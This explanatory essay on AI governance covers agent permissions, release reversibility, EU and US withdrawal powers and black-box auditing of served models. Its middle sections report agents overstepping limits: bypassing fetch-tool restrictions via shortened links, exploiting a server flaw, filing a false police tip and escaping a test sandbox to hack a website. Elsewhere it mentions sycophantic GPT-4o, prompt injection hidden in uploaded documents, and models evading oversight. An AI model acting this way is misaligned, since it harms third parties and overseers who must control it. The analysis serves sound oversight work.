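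Still, companies lack the protections that usually come with a licence. The order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not rely on it in court. Officials finished the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that they had not published it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and who has access to it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies that have read it are mostly large and that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. This secrecy entrenches large companies, and lower fees for small ones would not change that.

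高's article reports that the framework also exempts open-weight models for now. This spares small developers a review, but it leaves out the releases that are hardest to reverse.

Anthropic supports compulsory testing and letting the government block dangerous models, while Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on models and argue that open models increase competition and improve cyber defence. In September, six developers signed a joint commitment with the White House on internal controls and independent audits. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the result as continued self-regulation. The Senate draft would be a much larger change because it would let the federal government block unsafe models.

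### Permission to use a model

A model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner repair them and a criminal exploit them. Both may ask for the same description of the same flaw, so a rule about outputs can't easily separate them, and the provider has to consider who is asking.

One way to do this is staged release, in which a provider first gives a model to a few organisations and widens access later. Ideally, defenders can repair their systems before attackers get the same tool. Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from the public over safety concerns, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). By September, OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Staged release tends to favour large organisations, although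 small ones also have systems to defend. The June order tries to correct this by telling officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

Identity-checked access is more selective and can continue after a model's general release. Before switching on a restricted ability, the provider checks who the customer is, which organisation they belong to and what they want to use the ability for. It attaches the permission to the customer's account, monitors its use and withdraws it if something looks wrong. Everyone else gets the same model with stricter filters, or a different model.

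A provider may still admit a customer that others consider dangerous. The White House objected that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to the company told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that the organisation was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had revoked its access without needing the threat of export controls. So even if the initial check missed something, the provider could correct the mistake, which it could not have done if the organisation had downloaded the weights. Verified customers can also share their logins, and strict checks may shut out independent researchers who have no employer to vouch for them.

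The government's order of 12 June shows what happens when a rule makes a distinction that the provider can't apply. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. To apply it selectively, the company would have needed to know the nationality of everyone using its accounts. Instead, it disabled both models for all customers. If the bank's loan system had relied on Fable 5, the bank would have lost access to the model for nearly three weeks because of a concern unrelated to lending.

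### Giving an agent authority to act

A bank that is allowed to use a model as a loan agent still has to decide what the model can do by itself. The usual method comes from computer security, where administrators have long controlled what people and programs can access.

The bank first names a principal, the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that answers for what it does. This might be the head of lending. The bank also gives the agent its own identity. If the agent used a loan officer's password, it could do everything she can, and the records would not show which of them had acted.

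When an application arrives, the bank's authorisation software issues the agent a credential, a short digital file that other systems can check for forgery. The credential lists the actions it allows, which security engineers call its scope. The scope covers one application, and the credential expires after a day. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, the second agent should receive a credential with a narrower scope.

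A separate program, often called a gateway, checks each of the model's commands before carrying it out. It verifies that the credential is genuine and unexpired, that it covers the requested action, and that the amount is within the limit. Some actions also need a person's approval, which must be tied to an exact amount and account. Otherwise, the model could get approval for one payment and make another.

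The gateway records every command, including those it rejects, in a log that the agent cannot edit. If something goes wrong, the bank revokes the credential and the gateway rejects all further commands. Revoking the credential does not reverse actions the agent has already taken.

| Permission | What it covers in the loan system | What the bank's software enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The applicant's file, the lending policy and one credit bureau report | Access to this application only, for one day |
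| Propose | A decision, a loan amount and the text of a letter | Nothing takes effect until a loan officer confirms it |
| Execute alone | Requests for missing documents | Standard wording, and at most three requests per applicant |
| Execute after approval | Recording the decision, sending the letter and paying up to £15,000 | The amount and account must match the approval |
| No permission | Changing the lending policy, the log or its own permissions | The agent never receives a credential for these |

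Much of the technology already exists. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets people give an app access to their calendar without sharing their password. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues propose extending it so that a credential identifies the user, the agent and what the user has delegated. An outside organisation such as the credit bureau could then check whom an agent is acting for. But the bureau would have to accept these credentials, and one bank cannot arrange that alone. Alan Chan and colleagues therefore argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) for shared systems that link agents to responsible people, shape how agents deal with others, and detect and remedy harmful actions.

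### Why the limits can hold for an opaque model

The gateway checks a few facts about the payment command against a few fixed rules, regardless of why the model issued it. Engineers can read and test those rules like any other software. Nannini and colleagues accordingly treat enforcing privileges outside the generative model as one of the main cybersecurity issues for agents.

This gives a different kind of assurance from testing. Suppose the gateway allows at most n payments a day, each of at most a pounds. However badly the model behaves, the most it can wrongly pay out in a day is

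L = a × n

With 400 payments of up to £15,000, L is £6 million. The formula does not include the model's failure rate, so the limit holds even if an applicant takes control of the agent by hiding instructions in a bank statement. Replacing the model does not change L.

A busy bank cannot reduce the £6 million much by capping the number of payments without leaving customers waiting. Extra conditions are more useful. The gateway could pay only the amount in a signed agreement, and only into an account the bank has verified as the applicant's. A malfunctioning agent could still lend to people who can't repay, but it could not send money to anyone other than the applicant.

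An instruction in the system prompt gives no such assurance, because it works only if the model follows it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), for example, reports that during tests and internal use, the company's model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and reached data that was supposed to require a token or a fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

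Anthropic described most of these actions as "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not complete a task, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that one model, told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police learned about it only when Anthropic told them almost three months later.

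Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. They are examples, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate, and Anthropic is reporting on its own model. But a company has little reason to invent embarrassing incidents, and these incidents show that a capable model can take actions that its developer did not want and had not blocked.

A limit outside the model works only as well as the software that enforces it. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation, Claude may open only addresses that the user has supplied or that came from earlier searches and fetches. This makes it harder for an attacker to use hidden text to trick the model into sending out private data in a web address. But a shortened link redirects to a different address, so software that checks only the original address does not control where the request ends up. In an earlier incident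 reported by Axios, an outside test environment that was supposed to be closed allowed internet access because someone had misconfigured it.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic is changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely and has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The training may help with every task Claude does, but nobody can be sure how well it will work. Cutting off web access gives much stronger protection, but it prevents tests that need the live web, and a bank could not cut its loan agent off from all outside systems.

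### Where permissions fail

The simplest failure is a permission that is too broad. Giving an agent access to the whole customer database is quicker than building a credential for each application, and nobody notices the excess access until something goes wrong. Employees complain when an agent can't do something but rarely when it can do too much, so permissions also tend to accumulate. Expiry dates help because someone has to justify each renewal.

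Permissions that are harmless individually can be dangerous in combination. The loan agent is allowed to read an applicant's salary, read documents that strangers have uploaded, and send messages. Together, these permissions allow a stranger to hide an instruction in a document and have the agent send them someone else's salary. Anthropic warns in its documentation about mixing untrusted input with sensitive data in this way. An agent with 20 permissions has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so checking every combination by hand soon becomes impractical. The bank can avoid much of the problem by dividing the work between two agents. One could read uploaded documents but have no way to send messages, and pass only a few fixed fields, such as monthly income, to the agent that writes to applicants.

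Human approval can also become a formality. If the bank handles 200,000 applications over 250 working days, it has to decide 800 a day. A single loan officer approving them all in a seven-hour day would have about 30 seconds for each, barely enough to open the file. At three minutes each, the bank would need about six officers. It could let the agent approve small, clear cases alone and send only the others to people. It could also add a few deliberately wrong proposals to the queue each week and count how many the officers catch. If they catch none, their approval does little beyond determining who is blamed for mistakes.

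Even a perfectly enforced permission does not ensure good decisions. The agent stays within its authority if it proposes refusing every applicant with several part-time jobs. Addressing this requires rules about discrimination and tests of the decisions themselves.

Anyone who runs a copy of an open-weight model can remove the gateway, and no rule addressed to the original provider prevents this. But the systems an agent tries to use can still require permission. A criminal's agent needs a valid credential to use the bank's payment system, whatever model it runs on, so the bank's own checks still protect the bank. A website that accepts input from anyone, as the police tip form did, has much less protection. As freely available agents become more capable, more organisations will have to check who is behind a request.

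### What the law requires of agents

The EU AI Act does not define agents. Nannini and colleagues explain that an agent counts as an AI system under the Act, and that its legal duties depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. A bank's customer-service agent mainly has to meet transparency duties, but it becomes high-risk if the bank builds it into credit decisions.

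From December 2027, the high-risk rules will cover several parts of the permission system described above. Article 12 requires a system to record events automatically. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, override its decisions and stop it, and mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 15 requires protection against attackers. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so assigning it to an officer who has 30 seconds per file might not comply.

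None of these articles mentions scoped credentials, spending limits or revocation. Technical standards are supposed to supply such detail. Nannini and colleagues examined the drafts of January 2026 and expected the cybersecurity standard to cover where a system should enforce an agent's privileges. Most of the drafts had not then reached public consultation, and the standards bodies hoped to finish by the end of 2026. The Future Society concluded that the standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents. Nannini and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning may teach an agent to evade human oversight, which is another reason to keep the controls outside the model.

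Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions that are made solely by a machine and significantly affect someone. The regulation's preamble gives the example of automatically refusing an online credit application. European data protection authorities have advised that the restriction still applies when a person merely rubber-stamps the machine's result. The bank therefore has a strong reason to let the agent propose refusals but not issue them.

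American federal law has no comparable rules on what authority a company may give its agent. The June executive order instead directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use agents to obtain data unlawfully for criminal purposes. But the main computer-crime statute generally requires intentional access, and it is much less clear who has committed an offence when an agent gets round a barrier without being told to.

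## What can be undone after a model is released, and who can order it?

Limits on an agent's permissions reduce the damage it can do, but they don't repair damage already done. The table ranks six things from the easiest to the hardest to undo, as they typically are.

| What needs undoing | How to undo it | Typical time | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change to the system prompt | Restore the previous text | Minutes to hours | Answers already given |
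| A new version of a served model | Return to the saved weights | About a day | Decisions made in the meantime |
| An agent's action | Take a second action that offsets the first | Minutes, or never | Whatever the second action cannot reach |
| Training on particular data | Delete the model, retrain it or try to make it unlearn | Weeks to months | Copies of the model |
| Released weights | Remove the download page | Never, for existing copies | Every copy |
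| Dependence on a model | Give notice, retrain staff, correct records | Months to years | Lost skills, habits and trust |

The order of the last two is debatable, since dependence can fade while copies last indefinitely. Dependence comes last because withdrawing a model makes it worse, even though withdrawal helps with many other problems.

### Prompts and model versions

To reverse a prompt change, someone needs a saved copy of the old text and has to notice that something is wrong. Suppose an edit at the bank causes the model to wrongly refuse 2 per cent of applicants. The bank handles 800 applications a day and discovers the fault after 50 working days. It has then wrongly refused

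800 × 0.02 × 50 = 800 people

Restoring the prompt takes a minute, but finding those 800 people among 40,000 files takes much longer. The search is even harder if the bank did not record which prompt it used for each application.

Returning to an earlier version of a model takes more work, because the provider has to load the old weights onto its machines and redirect users' requests. OpenAI described one such rollback in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that the changes had together weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

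The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It edited the system prompt late that night, which quickly reduced much of the problem, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours and could not help anyone who had already acted on the model's advice.

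OpenAI could do this because it still had the old weights and ran the model itself. A bank that uses a provider's interface cannot order a rollback, so its best protection is to use a version that does not change. A rollback also removes an update's improvements, such as security fixes, so providers sometimes have to choose between two flawed versions.

### An agent's actions

Revoking an agent's credentials stops its next action but leaves the earlier ones in place. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem addressed a similar problem in databases. They proposed dividing a long transaction into steps and writing a compensating transaction for each one. If the fourth step fails, the software runs the compensations for the third, second and first.

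The bank could do the same with a loan. If the agent has reserved money, the bank can compensate by releasing it. If the agent has recorded a decision, the bank adds a corrected entry, and if it has sent a letter, the bank sends another. A payment to the wrong account is harder to correct, because the bank has to ask the receiving bank to return the money and the recipient may already have spent it.

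Compensation does not restore the original situation. An applicant who receives an approval and then a retraction may have signed a lease in between, leaving her worse off than if she had never heard from the bank. For some actions, no compensating step exists. If the agent sends someone's salary details to a stranger, the bank can apologise and pay damages, but the stranger still knows the salary.

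The bank can therefore put the step that is hardest to reverse last, and hold each payment for a day so that an officer can cancel it. It can also require human approval only for actions that no later step could adequately compensate for, which would give its officers more time to review each one.

### Training on particular data

Suppose a provider trained its model on medical records it had no right to use. It can delete its copy of the records immediately, but the model's weights still reflect them. Each record changed many weights slightly, and all later training started from the changed weights, so engineers cannot simply subtract one record's contribution.

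Retraining a model from scratch without particular records removes their influence but requires another full training run. Bourtoule and colleagues described a method that needs less computation for some models in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). They split the training data into portions, trained a separate model on each and combined the models' answers. To delete a record, they had to retrain only the model trained on it. This method suits foundation models poorly because each separate model learns from only a fraction of the data.

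Other methods fine-tune the finished model to stop it producing the unwanted information, but the information often stays in the weights. Zhang, Wang and colleagues showed this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) by rounding the weights of models that had supposedly unlearned something. Rounding is a routine step that lets a model run on cheaper hardware. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, the models retained on average 21 per cent of the unwanted knowledge before rounding and 83 per cent afterwards. This is probably because these methods change the weights so little that rounding largely cancels the change. A regulator who tested only the unrounded model would have greatly underestimated how much of the knowledge could return.

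The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has avoided this difficulty by ordering companies to delete whole models. It reasons that a company should not keep benefiting from data it obtained unlawfully. Its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, covered algorithms derived from that data. In 2021, the photo-storage company Everalbum had to delete face-recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in 2022 to delete models built with data its app had collected from children without their parents' consent. Under a 2023 settlement, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete images and algorithms from its face-recognition system and tell third parties to do the same.

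These were specialised systems, and most of the orders were settlements, so courts have had little opportunity to decide how far the FTC's power extends. A similar order against a foundation model could destroy something that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that thousands of businesses use, because of a tiny fraction of its training data. The threat would encourage providers to check their data, but a regulator might hesitate to carry it out, and an order to retrain the model by a fixed date would often be more proportionate. The European Data Protection Board accepted in Opinion 28/2024 that national authorities may order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed personal data, if erasure is proportionate.

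### Released weights

A provider that regrets publishing a model's weights can remove them from its website and ask other sites to do the same. This makes the model harder to find but has no effect on existing copies. Releasing a safer version doesn't stop people who prefer the old one from using it. In *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer et al., 2024), 18 experts with a wide range of views on open models accept that the harmful effects of open weights can be irrevocable and extremely difficult to monitor or restrict. A model that its provider meant to keep closed can also become impossible to recall if its weights are stolen.

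Since recall is impossible, a provider has to make the model safer before publishing it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted relearning the missing knowledge when fine-tuned on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a request, and the method works only for dangers the provider can identify before training.

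### Dependence and "AI debris"

OpenAI also had to reverse its withdrawal of GPT-4o. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around the model and others because they had grown attached to its manner. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers could have it back. He later said it was a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on for their work.

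OpenAI gave its own explanation in January 2026, when it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It said some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company retired the model on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice. By then, it said, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

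Organisations also come to depend on models. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) defines debris as what remains in an institution after it withdraws an AI system, and proposes six kinds, each with a question to identify it.

| Kind of debris | Question to ask after withdrawal | Possible example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Do records still contain the system's classifications? | Files that mark refused applicants as high-risk |
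| Procedural | Does the workflow still assume the system's outputs? | A form with a box for the model's score |
| Capability | Could staff do the task competently without the system? | Officers who can no longer assess a complicated payslip |
| Equity | Are particular people still suffering from past decisions? | An applicant who lost a house |
| Accountability | Can the institution name someone responsible for repairs? | The bank and the provider blame each other |
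| Legitimacy | Do outsiders still distrust the institution? | Customers who avoid the bank's next system |

Contaminated data may be the most serious problem for a lender, because a replacement model trained on the old files can learn the old model's mistakes.

Frimpong's two cases provide uneven evidence. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool after finding that it penalised CVs containing the word "women's". Recruiters had consulted the tool's ratings, but nobody has published an independent account of whether those ratings influenced hiring after Amazon abandoned it. Frimpong acknowledges that any claim about lasting effects at Amazon is an inference.

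The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that switching off a system does not compensate the people it has hurt. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authority used an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Youth-protection services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases. The government resigned in January 2021, and later that year fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Strict repayment rules and the officials who applied them also did much of the damage, and much of the harm occurred while the system was still running.

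Frimpong proposes a withdrawal checklist. An organisation would preserve the system's decision logs, look for contaminated records, compare its procedures with those it used before, keep an appeals channel open and name an officer responsible for what remains. Nobody has tested the checklist, and it requires an organisation to collect evidence that others could use against it. Frimpong therefore expects the checklist to work only if regulators or large customers demand it and the law gives some protection to those who report failures honestly.

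### What reversibility is worth

A simple calculation shows how much the ability to withdraw a model can matter. Suppose a release brings a gain of 10 if the model is safe and a loss of 100 if it is unsafe, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it is unsafe. If the provider cannot withdraw the model, the expected value is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1

If the provider can withdraw it quickly enough to limit the loss to 10, the expected value is

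0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = +8

The model is equally likely to be unsafe whether or not its release can be reversed, but only the reversible release is worthwhile. An irreversible release is worthwhile only if the chance that the model is unsafe is below about 9 per cent, whereas for a reversible release the limit is 50 per cent.

The second result depends on detecting the problem early. Suppose the loss grows by 10 a month until it reaches 100. The figure of +8 then assumes withdrawal after one month. If withdrawal takes t months, the expected value is 9 − t, which reaches zero at nine months. Some failures, such as a slight bias in lending, could easily take that long to find.

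Withdrawal can also do harm. Suppose it costs the people who rely on the model 20, and the provider or regulator mistakenly withdraws one safe model in ten before it has brought any benefit. The expected value then falls from 8 to

0.9 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20) − 0.1 × (10 + 20) = 3.3

Withdrawing an unsafe model is still right in this example, because a loss of 30 is better than a loss of 100. But the figures show why a regulator should care about false alarms and how easily customers can switch to an alternative. The figures also don't account for the possibility that the gains and losses fall on different people, and nobody can measure the 10 per cent with much confidence.

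Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave the general economic argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers whether to develop a natural area. If people expect to learn more later, an irreversible decision now has an extra disadvantage, because it prevents them from using what they learn. This holds even for people who don't mind risk.

The same reasoning suggests when a regulator should insist on more testing. Suppose a perfect test could reveal whether the model is safe. The provider would then release only a safe model, for an expected value of 9 before subtracting the cost of the test. Without the test, the provider should not make an irreversible release, so the expected value is 0 and the test adds 9. If the provider can withdraw the release, the test adds only 1, raising the expected value from 8 to 9. Real tests are far from perfect,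 but it makes sense to demand much more evidence before an irreversible release than before one the provider can reverse. Delay can also cause irreversible losses, for instance if a patient dies before a model helps find a treatment.

### The case for publishing weights anyway

A provider cannot take back published weights, but publishing them can make it easier for others to undo later changes. If the bank runs its own copy of a model, the provider cannot shut it off, even if ordered to, and the bank can return to the version it tested whenever an update goes wrong. An auditor with a copy can repeat an old test years later. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, users with suitable hardware could have kept the model.

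Bateman and colleagues add that open weights can speed up scientific and commercial innovation, spread power beyond a few companies, and let independent researchers find and help fix flaws. In July 2024 they found no compelling evidence that any major AI company had clearly been wrong to release an open model. They called that judgment tentative, and open models have since become much more capable.

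They also argue that a release decision should depend on marginal risk, the risk that the release adds to what already exists. If a similar model is already available for download, much of the loss of 100 might happen anyway. If the new release added a loss of only 20, its expected value would be 9 − 2 = +7, even though nobody could withdraw it.

This argument is strong for publishing a model that resembles existing ones but weak for publishing the first open model with a dangerous new ability. It can also be misleading when many developers use it in turn, since each may add a small risk to a baseline the others have already raised.

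A provider can reduce the conflict by serving a new model through an interface for some months before publishing the weights. Bateman and colleagues support such "precautionary friction" for some highly capable models. Problems that appear during this period are still reversible. But ordinary use through an interface won't show what people can do after removing the filters or fine-tuning the weights. The provider therefore also needs to test modified copies before publishing the weights.

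### The European Union's power to order a withdrawal

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to make providers of general-purpose models correct problems or take models off the market. The European Commission calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice". If they are not sufficient, it can demand information and evaluate a model, and then turn to Article 93 of the AI Act. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request a provider to do three things where "necessary and appropriate":

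- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties of providers;
- reduce a systemic risk, if a formal evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal aims to stop further supply, while recall aims to return or disable what customers already have. A provider that serves a model through an interface can achieve both by switching it off for European customers. A provider that releases open weights can stop offering the download but cannot recall copies already downloaded.

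Before requesting a measure, the Commission's AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. For example, a provider might commit to keep its previous model ready to run and to practise switching back to it. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this process to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the law. Christoph warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the office is reluctant to confront them.

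Article 93 uses the word "request", but under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

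Article 94 also gives these providers the procedural rights in the EU's general product law. They normally have at least ten working days to respond before the Commission requests a measure, but the Commission can act sooner if the matter is urgent.

So far, the publicly reported steps have been requests for information. The AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*) to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). On 11 September, in response to a question about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously mentioned recall publicly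 in connection with specific incidents (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked outside organisations. In one case, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers argue the AI Act does not cover testing because of its research exemption. If they are right, a power to remove models from the market may do little about a model that is dangerous before it is released.

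In November, the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The letter urges the EU to be ready to escalate as far as removing models from the market and imposing fines. Even a credible threat of these measures could be useful, since it gives providers a reason to offer binding commitments first.

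### Orders and shutdown duties in the United States

The American government acted much faster against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The shutdown came three days after the models' launch, and Anthropic called the order disproportionate, as Stan (2026) reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. The company reviewed a demonstration of the technique it believed had prompted the order, and found that it exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

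Outsiders cannot judge the government's evidence because it was never published, and Anthropic had an interest in minimising the problem. The order worked quickly, and the government could reverse it, because Anthropic ran the models itself. Speed is valuable when a model is doing serious harm, but a government that can act without giving its reasons is also more likely to withdraw a safe model by mistake, harming everyone who depends on it. A sensible compromise would allow an immediate suspension that expires after a short period unless the government justifies it.

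California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have required that, before training began, developers of the largest models be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". They would also have had to write down the conditions for doing so. A full shutdown meant stopping the training of a model and the operation of every copy and modified version under the developer's control. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers who used the clusters to train or run such models.

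The shutdown duty was limited to copies under the developer's control after supporters of open models complained that nobody could fulfil a broader duty once weights were published. The limit also let developers avoid much of the duty by publishing their weights. The bill required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, but a developer may not know which hospitals or power companies rely on its model. A shutdown plan would therefore be much more useful if those customers also had to show that they could keep working without the model. California's later law, SB 53, contains no shutdown duty.

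## What can an outsider verify about a model they cannot inspect?

A regulator that orders a provider to restore an earlier model needs a way to check that the provider has complied. Most outsiders have only black-box access, so they can send inputs and see outputs but nothing else. With only this access, an auditor must establish whether the provider still serves the model that passed the audit, whether auditors get the same answers as ordinary users, and whether the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Statistical tests can often expose a swapped model, and cryptography makes it riskier for a provider to lie to an auditor. An outsider can do much less about a model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

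### Is it still the same model?

Facchini's audits showed that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out that a provider can also save money by quietly switching to a smaller model or to a quantised copy, whose weights are rounded to make it cheaper to run. They examined several simple checks for such switches and found none reliable.

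| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ask the model what it is | Models named their family and developer, but gave their size or rounding correctly less than 5 per cent of the time |
| Train a classifier on the model's style | About 98 per cent accurate between different models in earlier work, but no better than guessing between a model and its quantised copy |
| Compare benchmark scores | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on a general-knowledge test, and its quantised copy 77.8 per cent |
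| Switch off randomness and demand identical answers | Hosted services never exactly matched a local copy of the same model, probably because of differences in hardware and software |

Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin proposed a more careful method, model equality testing, which Cai and colleagues also tried. The auditor needs a trusted copy of the model. She sends the same prompts to the copy and to the service, several times each because the answers vary, and counts how many tokens any two answers have in common at the same positions. She then calculates a quantity known as the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

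MMD² = average similarity within the copy's answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If both sets come from the same model, the service's answers resemble the copy's answers as closely as they resemble each other, and the terms roughly cancel. If instead answers share an average of 12 and 11 matching tokens within the two sets, but only 9.5 between them, the result is 12 + 11 − (2 × 9.5) = 4.

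The auditor runs a permutation test to find out whether chance could produce a 4. She pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates the figure, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits give 4 or more, she concludes that the models differ.

In Cai and colleagues' experiments, this test detected quantised copies of smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time. It did better with larger models, but no better than chance when the provider sent only a fifth of requests to the quantised copy. It can also raise false alarms, because two honest companies may run the same weights on different software.

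### Monitoring a single token

Text contains only a small part of what a model computes. Before choosing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token it could produce, and some services return the logarithms of the highest few. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these numbers to detect changes. They send a service the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities. After repeating this several times, they have an average for each token, which they compare with the averages from another date:

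S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |a_k − b_k|) / k

Here a₁ is the first token's average log probability in the earlier batch, b₁ is its average in the later one, and k is the number of distinct tokens that appeared. If three tokens averaged −0.69, −1.20 and −2.30 on the day of the audit and now average −0.78, −1.05 and −2.36, S is (0.09 + 0.15 + 0.06) / 3 = 0.10. Log probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nobody has changed anything, because a service processes requests alongside others and on different machines. A permutation test again shows whether 0.10 is more than the usual fluctuation.

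This method compares a service's current behavior with its past behavior, so it works on closed models and the auditor doesn't need a trusted copy of the model. A bank could start recording on the day its loan system passed an audit.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 58 altered versions of each of five open models, the largest of which had 8 billion weights. The table compares it with two older methods. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means the method perfectly separated altered from unaltered models. The costs assume hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

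| Method | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Repeated benchmark of 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Tracking can reportedly detect a single step of full fine-tuning on a single conversation, but all three methods performed poorly when the change was only a small adapter. In one model, a step of adapter training moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of full fine-tuning.

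The researchers also monitored 189 real services from ten providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might have expected stability because the weights are public. They found none in the 19 OpenAI services they followed. Nobody confirmed any of the changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply to questions. Lambda and Nebius would not share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

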